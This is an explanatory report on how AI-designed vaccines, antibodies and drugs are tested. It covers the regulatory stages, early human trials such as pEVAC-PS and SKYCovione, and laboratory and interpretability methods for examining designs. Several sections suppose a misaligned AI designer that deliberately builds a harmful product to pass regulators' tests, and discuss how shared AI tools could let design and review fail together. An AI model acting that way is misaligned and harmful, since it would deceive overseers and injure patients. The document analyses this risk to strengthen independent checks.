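# Testing AI-designed vaccines and drugs in a pandemic

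## The chain of checks between a design and a patient

Medical countermeasures are the vaccines, drugs and antibodies that doctors use against an infectious disease or a biological attack. A new one normally spends years in laboratory tests, animal studies and human trials before a regulator approves it for sale, and the regulator keeps monitoring it afterwards. Machine-learning systems have begun to propose the active ingredients of some of these products, and two influential advisory bodies in the United States want more investment in such AI-designed countermeasures so that they arrive sooner in the next pandemic. Whether the existing tests would catch a flaw in one of them is mostly a question of biology and statistics if the flaw is an ordinary mistake, but the question is harder if the AI put the flaw there on purpose.

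### What the products are

A vaccine prepares the immune system for a germ before the person meets it. The molecule that the immune system learns to recognise is called the antigen, and much of vaccine design consists of choosing it well. *Vaccine Development*, from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of vaccines and drugs, lists different ways to deliver it. Some vaccines contain a weakened germ, some contain only a part of one, and others carry just the genetic material for a single protein, which the body then produces in small amounts.

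A therapeutic antibody works without that preparation. Antibodies are proteins that the immune system makes to bind an antigen. A manufacturer can produce one well-chosen antibody in bulk, and doctors give it to people who are already ill or at high risk of infection. An antiviral drug is usually a much smaller molecule, often taken as a pill, that blocks a step the virus uses to enter cells or copy itself.

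Regulators hold vaccines to a stricter safety standard than drugs for the sick. Vaccines go to healthy people, so the bar is "extremely high", in the words of the World Health Organization's explainer *How are vaccines developed and produced?* (2025). According to FDA's *Development & Approval Process*, reviewers may accept risks in a treatment for a life-threatening disease with no other therapy that they would reject for a milder condition.

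### From design to general use

The stages are much the same in most countries. The table gives their usual order, with the American arrangements.

| Stage | Question | Who does the work | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Which molecule might protect or cure? | Company scientists, often with a university | The company; public research grants |
| Laboratory characterisation | Is the substance what the design specified? | The developer or a laboratory it hires | The developer |
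| Animal studies | Does it have the intended effect, and is it safe enough to try in people? | The developer or a laboratory it hires | The developer, sometimes with public money |
| Phase 1, 2 and 3 trials | Is it safe in people, at what dose, and does it work? | Doctors and trial staff, under a plan that the regulator has seen | The developer, sometimes with public money |
| Manufacturing control | Does each batch match the product that people received in the trials? | The manufacturer, with inspections by the regulator | The manufacturer |
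| Regulatory review | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | The regulator's scientists | Taxpayers, and applicants through fees |
| Monitoring in use | What harms appear once very many people take it? | Public agencies, manufacturers, and the doctors and patients who report problems | Taxpayers; manufacturers for the studies they owe the regulator |

The first stage, laboratory research, has traditionally been slow. It often takes 10 to 15 years for a vaccine, according to *How Vaccines are Developed and Approved for Use* from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

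Once a design exists, someone has to make the substance and check what they have made. NIH's *Vaccine Regulatory Case Study* (2024), a worked example from the US National Institutes of Health, lists this characterisation as a separate step in the first of its four stages. Chemists compare the molecule's sequence or structure with the design, look for contaminants and measure how the molecule binds to its target. A good result means that the substance matches the design, but it does not show whether the substance will help anyone. Animal studies give the first rough answer to that question. Researchers give the candidate to small animals such as mice, see whether an immune response follows, and often adjust the product and try again.

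The developer then sends the results to FDA in an Investigational New Drug application, the request to begin testing in people. Reviewers check whether the laboratories followed FDA's rules of good practice and whether a human trial would be reasonably safe. If they know enough about closely related vaccines, FDA may let human studies start before further toxicology work in animals is complete.

Phase 1 mainly tests safety at increasing doses in 20 to 100 volunteers, most of them healthy. Phase 2 enrols hundreds of people who resemble the intended recipients, to settle the dose and see how the immune response varies. In phase 3, thousands of people receive either the product or a comparator such as a placebo, and investigators count how many fall ill in each group. CDC gives 1,000 to 3,000 as the typical size of a phase 3 vaccine trial. The phases often overlap. During phases 2 and 3, neither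 the volunteers nor the scientists know who got what, which WHO describes as necessary to keep expectations from influencing their judgement of safety or benefit.

Several groups monitor a trial while it runs. Investigators report to the FDA and to an institutional review board, the ethics committee that protects volunteers, and report any safety concern immediately. Some trials must also have a data safety monitoring board, which regularly reviews the results as they accumulate, as Duke Human Vaccine Institute's *Vaccine Testing in People* explains.

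Manufacturing control runs alongside the trials. Makers produce vaccine in batches, called lots, and must show that the lots are consistent. After approval, they send FDA the test results for each lot, generally with samples so that the agency can repeat the tests, and they may not ship the lot until FDA releases it. The tests typically cover purity, potency, identity and sterility. They are good at finding a contaminated or weak lot, but they can miss a flaw in the design, because every correctly made lot will contain it and can pass.

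After the trials, the company applies for a licence. The FDA says a vaccine application can run to hundreds of thousands of pages. A team of physicians, statisticians, chemists, toxicologists and others reads it, sometimes with advice from a committee of outside experts who meet in public. For drugs, the agency generally expects two well-designed trials, in case chance or bias produced the first result, though one convincing trial can be enough when the disease is rare.

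Complete information about a drug's safety is impossible at the time of approval, according to Biotility, a training programme at the University of Florida. Safety monitoring therefore continues after approval. Anyone in the United States can report a suspected vaccine reaction to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, and researchers can use the Vaccine Safety Datalink to search the data of several health organisations for problems that nobody has reported.

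Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *Making Vaccines* puts the cost of bringing one vaccine through this process at $1 billion or more. The company that hopes to sell the vaccine normally pays most of this, but in an emergency the government may take on part of the risk, for instance by paying for factories before anyone knows whether the vaccine works. Companies submitting new drugs must also pay user fees that support FDA's operations, according to Friends of Cancer Research, a US advocacy group. The regulator therefore draws some of its income from the firms it regulates, though this does not prove that the fees influence its decisions.

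### The push for AI-made countermeasures

Any time saved in this long chain is valuable in a pandemic, and AI seems likely to save the most in the first stage. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, notes that in early 2020 vaccine designers worked for about six weeks without a solved structure of the coronavirus's spike protein, the antigen in most of the later vaccines. The report says current prediction software should supply a comparable structure within hours. AI could also save time in developing antibodies. Before AI, researchers had to find a recovered patient and isolate the right immune cells from that person's blood, but in future they may be able to design the antibody on a computer from the virus's sequence alone.

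On that basis, the National Academies recommended that federal health and defence agencies fund AI tools for designing countermeasures. They also want a standing public–private partnership modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that sped up COVID-19 vaccines. The partnership would give developers AI tools and computing power, and could start work quickly in an emergency.

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a privately funded group of former senior US policymakers, went in the same direction in July 2026. Its *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) added AI to an earlier list of fifteen technologies that the United States should develop against biological threats. The update calls for investment in AI-assisted discovery of countermeasures and for AI that helps to identify "the most promising research and testing approaches". The Commission discusses the risk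 that people will misuse AI to make biological weapons, but not the possibility that the AI designing the countermeasure is itself the problem.

Neither proposal removes the later stages. The National Academies describe the output of these tools as guidance for experiments, which is about right given how little human evidence there is. Technology Networks' *AI Vaccine Research Surges as the First AI-Designed Vaccine Enters Trials* reports that one vaccine, whose makers describe its antigen as AI-designed, has gone through a first trial in 39 volunteers. But when design takes days and trials take years, most of the pressure to save time during an outbreak will fall on the trials. US law already provides a faster route through emergency use authorization, which permits the use of an unapproved product on less evidence than full approval needs.

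FDA's own rules on AI mostly do not cover the design stage. *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (FDA, 2025) explains how companies can show that an AI model is credible when its output serves as evidence of safety, effectiveness or quality, but it expressly excludes AI in drug discovery. It was still a draft in June 2026, although FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* reports more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023. In January 2026, FDA and the European Medicines Agency published a set of principles that also covers early research, but *EMA And FDA Align On Good AI Practice In Drug Development* (Spontoni, 2026) notes that companies need not follow it.

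There is a decent argument for leaving design out of the checks, but it depends entirely on the tests. If they are good, it should not matter whether a molecule came from a chemist, a lucky accident or a neural network. However, researchers developed those tests for products whose designers wanted them to be safe.

### Three kinds of failure

The most common problem with a new product is that it does not work. Companies drop many candidates during trials, and comparing them with a placebo is a direct way to find the ineffective ones. An ineffective product that passes its trials still does harm in a pandemic, because people who believe they are protected take more risks and because it takes up factories and trial volunteers that a better product needs.

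A product can also work but injure people by accident. For example, the antigen might resemble a human protein, or the drug might damage the liver in a small minority of patients. These are honest errors. Nobody intended them and nobody is hiding them, so each further test is another chance to find them. Larger trials detect rarer harms, and longer trials detect harms that take more time to appear.

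Harm can also be by design, when the designer, human or AI, wants a harmful product to pass the checks. This is still hypothetical for AI designers, but it worries people who study misaligned AI, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers and users did not intend. If such a system designed a vaccine, people deciding whether to take it could not rely on the system's assurance that it was safe, or on any safety analysis the system had produced or could influence. They would need a check that does not depend on trusting the AI.

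Accidental and deliberate harms may look identical in the vial, but a passed test is less reassuring about deliberate ones. A pass is reassuring to the extent that a harmful product would probably have failed. Regulators can judge that probability for accidents from decades of experience with earlier products, including ones that went wrong. They have no such record for a designer that knows the tests and chooses a harmful product with them in mind. In the worst case, that product would pass almost as often as a safe one, so a pass would be almost no evidence of safety.

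### What makes a check external

A check is external to a designer when other people carry it out, have the power to reject the design, and use data the designer did not supply and tools the designer did not make or influence. Few existing checks meet all four conditions.

FDA's reviewers are outside the company that made the drug, and they can keep it off the market. Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness* states that a drug may not go on sale in the United States without the agency's approval. But the review relies mostly on the company's own data. Companies test their own drugs and send in the results, and FDA says its drug centre "doesn't actually test drugs itself" apart from some limited research. The samples that accompany vaccine lots are a partial exception. The outside advisory committee brings in different people, but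 FDA is free to ignore its advice. The reporting systems gather data from patients and clinics as well as from the company, but only after people have taken the product, and a report cannot by itself take anything off the market.

Separate tools used to be an easy condition to meet, because a reviewer with a calculator and a toxicology textbook shared very little equipment with the designer. That is changing. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Updates For The Life Sciences Industry Q1 2026* (2026) reports that in December 2025 FDA gave all its staff AI agents, programs that carry out tasks of several steps, for work that includes pre-market reviews and inspections. Companies can also use AI models to run fewer animal studies, which FDA's draft guidance gives as an example of current practice. This doesn't show that reviewers' software has anything in common with designers', but if both relied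 on the same underlying model, one defect could cause both the design and the review to fail. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail together because they share a weakness.

The existing system mainly relies on the regulator being independent of the company, because the company has a reason to mislead. If the AI is untrustworthy, the people checking its work need to be independent of the AI. A company technician who makes the protein, injects the mice and examines the tissue under a microscope is more independent of the AI than a government reviewer who relies on a summary from the same model. However, the technician usually lacks the reviewer's power to stop the product.

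## How AI designs a vaccine or drug, and what human trials have shown

Design software produces a list of candidate molecules, but researchers still do most of the testing in the laboratory. Very few candidates have been tested in people, and those that have differ a lot in how much of the product a computer designed.

### From a target to a shortlist

Designers begin with a target, the molecule that a drug should act on or that a vaccine should teach the immune system to recognise. For a coronavirus vaccine, this is usually the spike protein or just its receptor-binding domain, the part that attaches to human cells. The designers then gather the genetic sequences of the virus and its relatives, the three-dimensional structures of its proteins and, where available, structures that show where known antibodies attach.

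Older computational methods follow rules that people wrote. A program might line up the sequences of related viruses, reconstruct their family tree and calculate a sequence that is close to all of them. Another might use physics to estimate the energy of a protein's shape and look for changes that would make the protein more stable. Generative models instead learn statistical patterns from very large collections of known proteins or drug-like molecules, then produce new ones that fit those patterns. Some start from a random arrangement of atoms and adjust it in many small steps until it resembles a plausible protein with the features the user asked for. Scientists can usually explain why each part of a molecule designed with the older methods is there, but the only explanation for a generative model's design may be that the model gave it a high score.

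Either kind of software can propose far more candidates than anyone could make, so developers rank them first. Programs predict whether each protein will fold properly, how tightly it will bind and how easy it will be to manufacture. For a pill, they also predict absorption and toxicity. The developer then makes and tests the top few. Developers have plenty of data on protein structures to train these programs, but very little on how human immune systems respond to proteins that have never existed in nature. The predictions are therefore likely to be least reliable for immune responses, which matter most to patients.

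The Cambridge vaccine pEVAC-PS, given to the 39 volunteers mentioned earlier, was chosen from only eight candidates. It targets the sarbecoviruses, a group that includes the virus behind COVID-19, the one behind the SARS outbreak of 2002–2004 and many bat viruses. In June 2020 the team collected the known spike sequences and calculated a receptor-binding domain as close as possible to the whole group. They then changed some versions at the places where three known antibodies attach. In two versions, they added a sugar molecule to cover a region that differs between the viruses, so that the immune system would concentrate on the regions they share. This gave six designs. The team also made two of the six in a second form that stays attached to the cell surface.

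The team gave each of the eight candidates to six mice, and gave other mice either the ordinary receptor-binding domain of the COVID-19 virus or salt water. The antibodies from the first calculated design bound to four test viruses no better than those from the ordinary domain. Adding the sugar to one version improved binding to two of the four viruses, but adding it to another version made no difference. The team tested the better of these two versions in more animals and then in people. It therefore chose the antigen using antibodies from mouse blood as well as software, and would have picked a different molecule if it had relied on the first calculation.

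### Which product was first

Several groups claim a first. They can nearly all be right, because they are counting different things.

| Product | What the computer designed | Kind of software | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SKYCovione (COVID-19 vaccine) | The particle that carries the antigen | Older protein-design methods | Approved in South Korea, 2022 |
| pEVAC-PS (sarbecovirus vaccine) | The antigen | Mostly older methods; its makers also cite machine learning | Phase 1 complete |
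| GBP511 (sarbecovirus vaccine) | The particle that carries the antigens | Older protein-design methods | Phase 1/2 under way |
| Rentosertib (lung-disease drug) | The drug molecule | Generative models | Phase 2a complete |

SKYCovione has the strongest claim to be the first approved product. *First vaccine targeting SARS virus family enters human trials*, from the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design, which helped to invent the vaccine, calls it the first computer-designed medicine to win regulatory approval. But the computer designed only the scaffold, which does not exist in nature, and not the viral receptor-binding domain attached to it. *Recombinant Protein Vaccines against Human Betacoronaviruses*, a review of the field, describes the vaccine as a hollow protein particle that assembles itself from two components and displays 60 copies of that domain.

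In pEVAC-PS, by contrast, the antigen is artificial and the delivery method, a ring of DNA, is standard. The University of Cambridge describes pEVAC-PS as the first vaccine tested in humans with an active component "designed entirely by computer simulations", and says that the team used machine learning. The Conversation's *World's first AI‑designed vaccine explained* (2026) credits the design entirely to AI. This overstates AI's role, because aligning sequences, building a family tree and calculating a protein's stability are all older techniques. People also decided which antibody sites to alter, so it is fair to call the vaccine computer-designed, but not entirely so.

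One of GBP511's inventors calls it the first vaccine in human testing that is meant to protect against several strains of the COVID-19 virus as well as related coronaviruses. This claim is harder to defend. GBP511's trial began enrolling in January 2026, but the first volunteer joined a trial of a vaccine with much the same aim on 14 December 2021, according to ISRCTN's *Phase I vaccine study of pEVAC-PS coronavirus vaccine* (2021), an entry in a public register of clinical trials.

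If "AI-designed" means that a machine-learning system proposed the active ingredient, then SKYCovione and GBP511 do not qualify, pEVAC-PS may not, and the clearest example is a drug rather than a vaccine. People have taken an approved vaccine with a computer-designed scaffold, but that is weak evidence about an antigen from a generative model, because the immune system is meant to respond to the antigen rather than the scaffold.

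### SKYCovione and its successor

The South Korean company SK bioscience tested SKYCovione in trials with an adjuvant, a substance that strengthens the immune response. *Advances in virus-like particle-based SARS-CoV-2 vaccines*, another review, describes a first study in which Korean adults aged 19 to 85 received two doses of either 10 or 25 micrograms, with or without the adjuvant. The version with the adjuvant was well tolerated and produced a strong response.

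The phase 3 trial enrolled 4,036 adults in six countries and compared two 25-microgram doses of SKYCovione, given four weeks apart, with the AstraZeneca vaccine. *A Comprehensive Review of the Protein Subunit Vaccines Against COVID-19* reports that, two weeks after the second dose, the SKYCovione group had 2.93 times the AstraZeneca group's level of neutralising antibodies, the kind that stop a virus from infecting cells in a laboratory test. The review describes the safety results as favourable, with mild or moderate reactions.

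This is the largest human trial of any of these vaccines, and the designed particle worked as its designers hoped. But the main comparison was of antibody levels, not rates of illness. That was sensible because effective vaccines were already available and a placebo would have been hard to justify. As a result, the vaccine's protection is inferred from antibodies and from what doctors knew about the AstraZeneca vaccine. SKYCovione arrived after most South Koreans had received other vaccines, and few people took it.

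In animal studies, the vaccine also produced antibodies against the scaffold particle itself, at levels similar to or slightly below those against the viral domain, as *Recombinant Protein Vaccines against Human Betacoronaviruses* notes. Nobody has linked these antibodies to any harm. In monkeys they rose together with the useful antibodies, which suggests that they did not interfere. Still, an artificial part included only to hold the antigen can have biological effects of its own, and developers are now using the technology in more products. One is FluMos-v2, an influenza vaccine with antigens from six strains, which is in a phase 1 trial at NIH.

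Another vaccine, GBP511, carries four receptor-binding domains: two from the COVID-19 virus, one from the original SARS virus and one from a bat virus. It is meant to train the immune system to recognise what the four have in common. Animals that received it survived or resisted related viruses that were not in the vaccine. The Institute for Protein Design reports that the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international fund for vaccines, has put about $65 million into the programme. The phase 1/2 trial has sites in Perth, Australia, and will enrol about 368 healthy adults. It will compare GBP511 with Comirnaty, the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine already available, to see whether GBP511 gives a broader response. Investigators expect results by 2028. Even a good result would be based on antibodies in blood samples, because nobody can run a trial of protection against a bat virus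 that has not yet infected people.

### pEVAC-PS

The prediction registered in advance for the pEVAC-PS trial was that the vaccine would be safe and tolerable and would provide immunity across the range of sarbecoviruses.

Investigators in Southampton and Cambridge gave volunteers aged 18 to 50 two doses, four weeks apart, using a fine jet of liquid instead of a needle. Four groups received doses from 0.2 to 1.2 milligrams, and investigators checked the safety of each dose before giving the next group a higher one. The volunteers kept symptom diaries, had blood tests and returned for follow-up over at least six months. The trial was open label, so everyone knew what they were getting, and the registered plan had no placebo group.

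The safety results were good for a trial of this size. Most reactions were mild or moderate, and *Preventing the next pandemic using AI-designed vaccines* (Foster) reports no clear increase in reactions at higher doses. *Researchers test single vaccine built to prevent future coronavirus pandemics* (Lutton, 2026) reports no serious side effects. Seven reactions were classed as severe, a category that would include a fever or headache bad enough to stop normal activity, but all seven occurred in one person in the lowest-dose group. The researchers attributed them to a COVID-19 infection that happened to begin within a week of the injection. That explanation is plausible, particularly as nobody had a severe reaction after a second dose, but it is hard to confirm without a placebo group to show how often such coincidences occur.

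The immune response was weaker than the designers had predicted. Volunteers produced antibodies that bound to the vaccine's antigen, especially at the highest dose, but the response was modest and varied a lot from person to person. Neutralising antibodies rose slightly against the Delta and Omicron variants. Foster describes the activity against the original COVID-19 virus and the 2002 SARS virus as limited. Pharmaphorum's *First human trial backs AI-designed 'universal' vaccine* quotes the trial's investigators, who acknowledge in the *Journal of Infection* that the vaccine has not shown "broad or robust neutralising activity".

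The researchers argue that the results still support the design. When they tested the volunteers' blood against small fragments of the antigen, antibodies attached to regions that many sarbecoviruses share, as the design intended. Antibodies of this kind sometimes protect by recruiting other parts of the immune system, even if they neutralise poorly in a dish. This is a reasonable argument for a phase 2 trial, which the team is planning. It is weak evidence of protection, because the researchers did not measure whether the vaccine protected anyone.

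The weak response has at least three possible explanations, and the trial cannot distinguish between them. Its investigators favour timing. Recruitment ran from December 2021 to September 2023, through several Omicron waves and booster campaigns. All the volunteers had already had two or three vaccine doses, and many were exposed to the virus during the study. This makes it hard to detect a small rise in antibodies or to know what caused it.

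The delivery method may also be at fault. In mice that had already received the AstraZeneca vaccine, a booster with the same antigen produced neutralising antibodies against the SARS virus when a harmless virus carried it, but not when DNA did. The volunteers had also been vaccinated before and received DNA. Dose could matter too, since the second group of adults received 0.4 milligrams per injection, the same amount that guinea pigs weighing around a kilogram or less had responded well to. The antigen itself may also work less well in people than it did in animals.

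The universities' announcements were less cautious than the investigators' paper. The University of Southampton's *Southampton helps trial new 'universal vaccine' technology* (2026) states that the trial "proves the effectiveness" of a new way of designing vaccines, which contradicts the results. The University of Cambridge published almost the same text with "safety" in place of "effectiveness". That claim is closer to the results but still too strong, because a trial with 39 volunteers has about a two-in-three chance of missing a serious reaction that affects one person in a hundred.

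### Drugs and antibodies

Rentosertib is the best-known drug from generative models to have been tested in a controlled trial in patients. It is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used machine learning both to choose the target, a human protein involved in scarring, and to propose the molecule. In a small, short phase 2a trial, which mainly tested safety, patients on the highest dose ended with better lung capacity than patients on placebo. Some patients stopped treatment because of side effects, most often liver problems or diarrhoea. These are familiar problems with new pills, and ordinary blood tests and patient reports detected them. The improvement in lung capacity is encouraging, but groups this small can differ by chance, so a larger trial is needed to show whether it is real.

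Among antibodies engineered with machine learning, GB-0895, from the American company Generate:Biomedicines, is probably the furthest along. It has reached phase 3 trials for severe asthma. The company designed it to bind tightly and last longer in the body, so that patients need fewer injections. An approved asthma antibody already blocks the same target, so there is much less uncertainty about whether blocking it will help.

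Neither product prevents or treats an infection, but they are relevant as examples of molecules designed with the help of machine learning going through the same trials as any other medicine, including comparison with a placebo. Asthma and lung fibrosis are chronic diseases, so the developers were not under pressure from an outbreak to skip a stage.

### What so small a record can support

Trials in people have helped to show whether the products work. pEVAC-PS looked promising in computer predictions and animal studies, but a trial in just 39 people showed that its neutralising response was not yet good enough. A government that had rushed to buy the vaccine because it produced antibodies in rabbits against every variant the team tested would probably have been disappointed, and would have spent far more than the trial cost.

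Software has been best at predicting outcomes that depend closely on physics. The SKYCovione particle assembled and displayed its antigen as planned, and the pEVAC-PS antigen directed at least some antibodies to the intended regions. The strength of a person's immune response was much harder to predict. The two vaccines' results may differ partly because SKYCovione used a natural antigen that other vaccines had already shown to work.

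There is almost no evidence about rare harms. SKYCovione's phase 3 trial, by far the largest of the vaccine trials, could easily have missed a reaction that affects one person in ten thousand, and too few people took the vaccine afterwards to reveal one. No product with an active ingredient from a generative model has been in general use. The absence of any known disaster is therefore weak evidence of safety, since we would see the same record if one such product in twenty carried a rare but serious risk.

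The products that reach trials are also a favourable sample, because developers drop weak or toxic candidates early. They seldom publish these failures, so nobody outside the companies knows how often AI proposes something harmful. Every team here wanted its product to be safe, so the trials provide evidence only about mistakes, not deliberate harm.

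## Examining the parts of a design that nobody can explain

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and biologists call each position in the chain a residue. A generative model's output usually doesn't include reasons for the residues in a design. Analysts may recognise what most of them do, because a natural protein has the same residues in the same places, but dozens may remain that nobody can explain. Some of these probably help in ways nobody has worked out, and others may do nothing. But one could do something harmful that the developer never thought to test for. Laboratories can investigate these residues in several ways, most of which are older than AI.

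### Identity and resemblance

Analysts first confirm that the substance in the vial matches the design file. For a protein, they usually cut the chain into short pieces with an enzyme and weigh the pieces in a mass spectrometer, which can detect most swaps of one residue for another. For a DNA or mRNA vaccine, they read the genetic sequence directly. This identity check is among the most reliable in the testing process, and it doesn't depend on trusting the AI. It identifies the unexplained residues but doesn't show what they do.

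They then search databases for known proteins with similar sequences, including toxins and allergens. The search works because natural proteins with similar sequences tend to do similar things, but a generated protein can do the same thing as a natural one with a very different sequence. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, describe working enzymes from one model that shared as little as 31% of their sequence with natural ones, and a fluorescent protein from another that shared 58% with its closest known relative. If a useful function can survive that much change, a harmful one presumably can too, so finding no match to a toxin or allergen is less reassuring for a generated protein than for a natural one. Some databases also have few entries. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that, as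 of 2025, a standard database of short functional patterns in proteins held only about 350.

Companies that make DNA to order face the same problem, because they compare orders with lists of dangerous sequences. Chan and colleagues describe a study in which existing screening tools did not reliably detect AI-redesigned versions of harmful proteins, but revised tools did substantially better.

Some researchers now try to predict what a protein does instead of checking what it resembles. In *BioFirewall*, Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) built a screen that checks plans for editing the human genome before anyone orders the DNA. They tested a classifier for its toxic-protein check on 482 safe stand-ins for toxins and 362 harmless proteins. When they set it to flag about one harmless protein in 90, it caught 72% of the stand-ins, while a search for similar sequences caught 21%.

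That is a large improvement, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 89%. A much cruder classifier, which looked only at how much of each amino acid a protein contained, caught 56%, so much of the success may come from a statistical shortcut. Ali and colleagues do not claim that recognising function gave their classifier an advantage at that setting. The released software uses a simpler method than the classifier they tested.

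General-purpose language models were poor substitutes. Three of the five the team tried classified almost every toxin stand-in they scored as harmless. A fourth caught 78% of the stand-ins it scored but also flagged 18% of the harmless proteins it scored.

These results cover proteins that resemble toxins in ways a computer can learn. Screening at the design stage might still miss harms more typical of a vaccine, such as an antigen that provokes antibodies against the patient's own tissue. The classifier also relies on ESM-2, a model that was trained on natural proteins, like many design tools, so it could miss the same problems they do.

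### Shape and unintended binding

An experimental structure shows where the atoms are, so analysts can see what each unexplained residue touches. A residue that fills a gap in the protein's core is probably there for stability, but one on the surface, far from the part that binds the target, is harder to explain. Flexible parts of the protein often come out blurred or missing in these structures. Prediction software is much faster than an experiment, but it adds little if the designer used the same software to choose the molecule.

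The structure doesn't show what else the molecule will bind in the body, so laboratories test that directly. For an antibody, they can grow cells that display thousands of different human proteins and see which proteins the antibody sticks to. They also apply it to thin slices of human tissue. For a pill, they test it against a panel of receptors, enzymes and the channels that control the heartbeat. For a vaccine, they also need to test the antibodies it provokes, which may bind something unexpected even if the antigen doesn't. This requires blood from vaccinated animals or people.

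A panel can reveal binding only to the proteins it contains, in the form the laboratory presents them. This limit had fatal consequences in a cancer trial that doctors reported in 2013. Researchers had altered an immune receptor to bind a tumour protein more tightly, and they knew exactly which residues they had changed and why. The first two patients who received cells carrying the receptor died of heart damage within days. Laboratory tests before the trial had not revealed that the receptor also recognised titin, a protein in heart muscle. Researchers later reproduced the effect using beating heart cells that they had grown from stem cells.

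### Undoing the changes

A more direct way to learn what a residue does is to replace it and measure the effect. Suppose a harmless designed protein has 200 residues, and nobody can explain why 30 of them differ from those in a natural protein. Technicians make 30 versions of the design, each with one of those residues changed back to the natural one, and compare them with the original design. If a version binds its target less well, the residue that was replaced was helping with binding.

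Reverting one change at a time works well when each change acts alone. But suppose two changes brace the same loop of the protein. Reverting either one lowers the temperature at which the protein unfolds by only one degree, because the other still holds the loop in place. Both changes would therefore look almost useless, even though reverting them together lowers that temperature by fifteen degrees.

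To find every interaction of this kind, the technicians would have to revert the 30 changes in pairs, of which there are 435 (30 × 29 ÷ 2). Three changes could also interact. The table also shows how many mice each round would need at six per version, the number the Cambridge team used for each candidate.

| Changes reverted together | Versions to make | Mice at six per version |
|---|---|---|
| One | 30 | 180 |
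| Two | 435 | 2,610 |
| Three | 4,060 | 24,360 |

Testing every possible combination would take more than a billion versions.

Laboratories could test all 435 pairs if the measurement were simple. In deep mutational scanning, they make thousands of variants of a protein and measure them together. Chan and colleagues cite its use to find which mutations in the coronavirus spike help the virus escape antibodies. But the method works for properties such as binding and stability, which the designer has usually optimised already. Most effects that would injure a patient appear only in a whole animal or a person, where testing hundreds of versions is not feasible.

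Some designs, such as the scaffold in SKYCovione, have no natural version to go back to. Analysts can still replace each residue with alanine, a small and fairly inert amino acid, but they then have to test every residue. A 200-residue protein has 200 single replacements and 19,900 possible pairs of replacements.

Simplifying a design takes far less work than explaining it. The technicians can revert one change at a time, keeping each reversion if it causes no measurable loss. One pass takes at most 30 versions and might leave ten changes, each of which made a difference when the technicians tested it. That leaves much less to explain, although a change that improves stability could still have a second effect that nobody measured.

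### Looking inside the models

Researchers have also tried to find out what the models have learned about biology. A model's units, called neurons, are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that translates the activity of these neurons into a much larger set of "features", only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one thing a biologist would recognise.

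Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, did this for a small version of ESM-2. In a single layer, they matched up to 2,548 features to known concepts such as binding sites, compared with at most 46 neurons. The matches vanished when they scrambled the model's weights, so the features seem to reflect something the model learned. But the standard annotations covered fewer than 20% of the features. For others, they had a language model write descriptions and checked whether these predicted how strongly each feature would respond to new proteins. The median correlation was 0.72, so a typical description accounted for about half of the variation.

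Later projects have been more ambitious. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) uses 16,384 features from a much larger protein model. GPT-5 agents have labelled every feature, but each label is a hypothesis until someone tests it. *Structure, Not Sequence* (2026) traces how features combine inside ESMFold, a program that predicts protein structures, and reports that known biochemistry supports about 73% of the links. The other links could be new biology or mistakes in the tracing.

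The work closest to a real product concerns nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* examines features associated with heat resistance. It identifies known causes of stability, including chemical bridges called disulfide bonds, and residues that nobody had previously linked to it. The new residues are still only candidates, and experts had to interpret the features by hand. In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams and colleagues (2025) also found features that helped with predictions but had no known function, and they suggest that these features reflect undiscovered mechanisms.

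Even when a feature matches a concept, the model may not use that feature to produce the concept. Simon and Zou have some evidence that a model can do so, because adjusting certain features changed its predictions in ways they could interpret. But *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (2025) reports that a good match does not guarantee control over the antibodies a model generates. *From conservation scores to language models* warns of the same problem with an older method, which examines the links a model draws between residues. Up to 63% of the strongest links join residues that are close together in the folded protein, compared with 1.3% by chance. The model has clearly learned something about structure, but it may not use this to make predictions.

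Results for DNA models are weaker, and an interpretation that looks convincing in its developers' examples may not hold elsewhere. The developers of Evo 2, which was trained on 9 trillion letters of DNA, reported a feature that responds to prophages, the viral sequences that lodge in bacterial genomes. *LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) tested the feature on 80 bacterial genomes containing 386 verified prophages. It identified them clearly in some genomes but produced mostly noise in others. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.636, while the best conventional tool scored about 0.79.

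Sometimes a model has learned less than it seems to have. *The Mechanistic Invariance Test* (2026) examined five DNA models on promoters, the stretches where a cell starts to read a gene. The models had learned which letters are common there, but not where the important elements have to be. A physics-based model with about 100 parameters did better than models with up to a billion. *Probing 3D Chromatin Structure Awareness in Evo2 DNA Language Model* (2026) found that Evo 2 could not distinguish sequences that control how DNA folds from matched random ones.

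Chan and colleagues conclude that interpretability results for biological models are preliminary and "largely correlational rather than causal". That seems right. The research also leaves a gap for anyone judging a vaccine, because most of it explains how a model represents proteins in general, not why a design program chose residue 112 in a particular antigen. Even a correct explanation of that choice would only describe what the model associated with the residue. Laboratory tests would still be needed to find out whether the residue has that effect in a patient, and whether it has any others.

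### Accepting only designs that people can explain

One response is to reject any design with parts that nobody can explain. Developers would have to give a reason for each difference from a known protein, or simplify the design until they could. Regulators would then never have to rely on the model's prediction about a residue that nobody understands.

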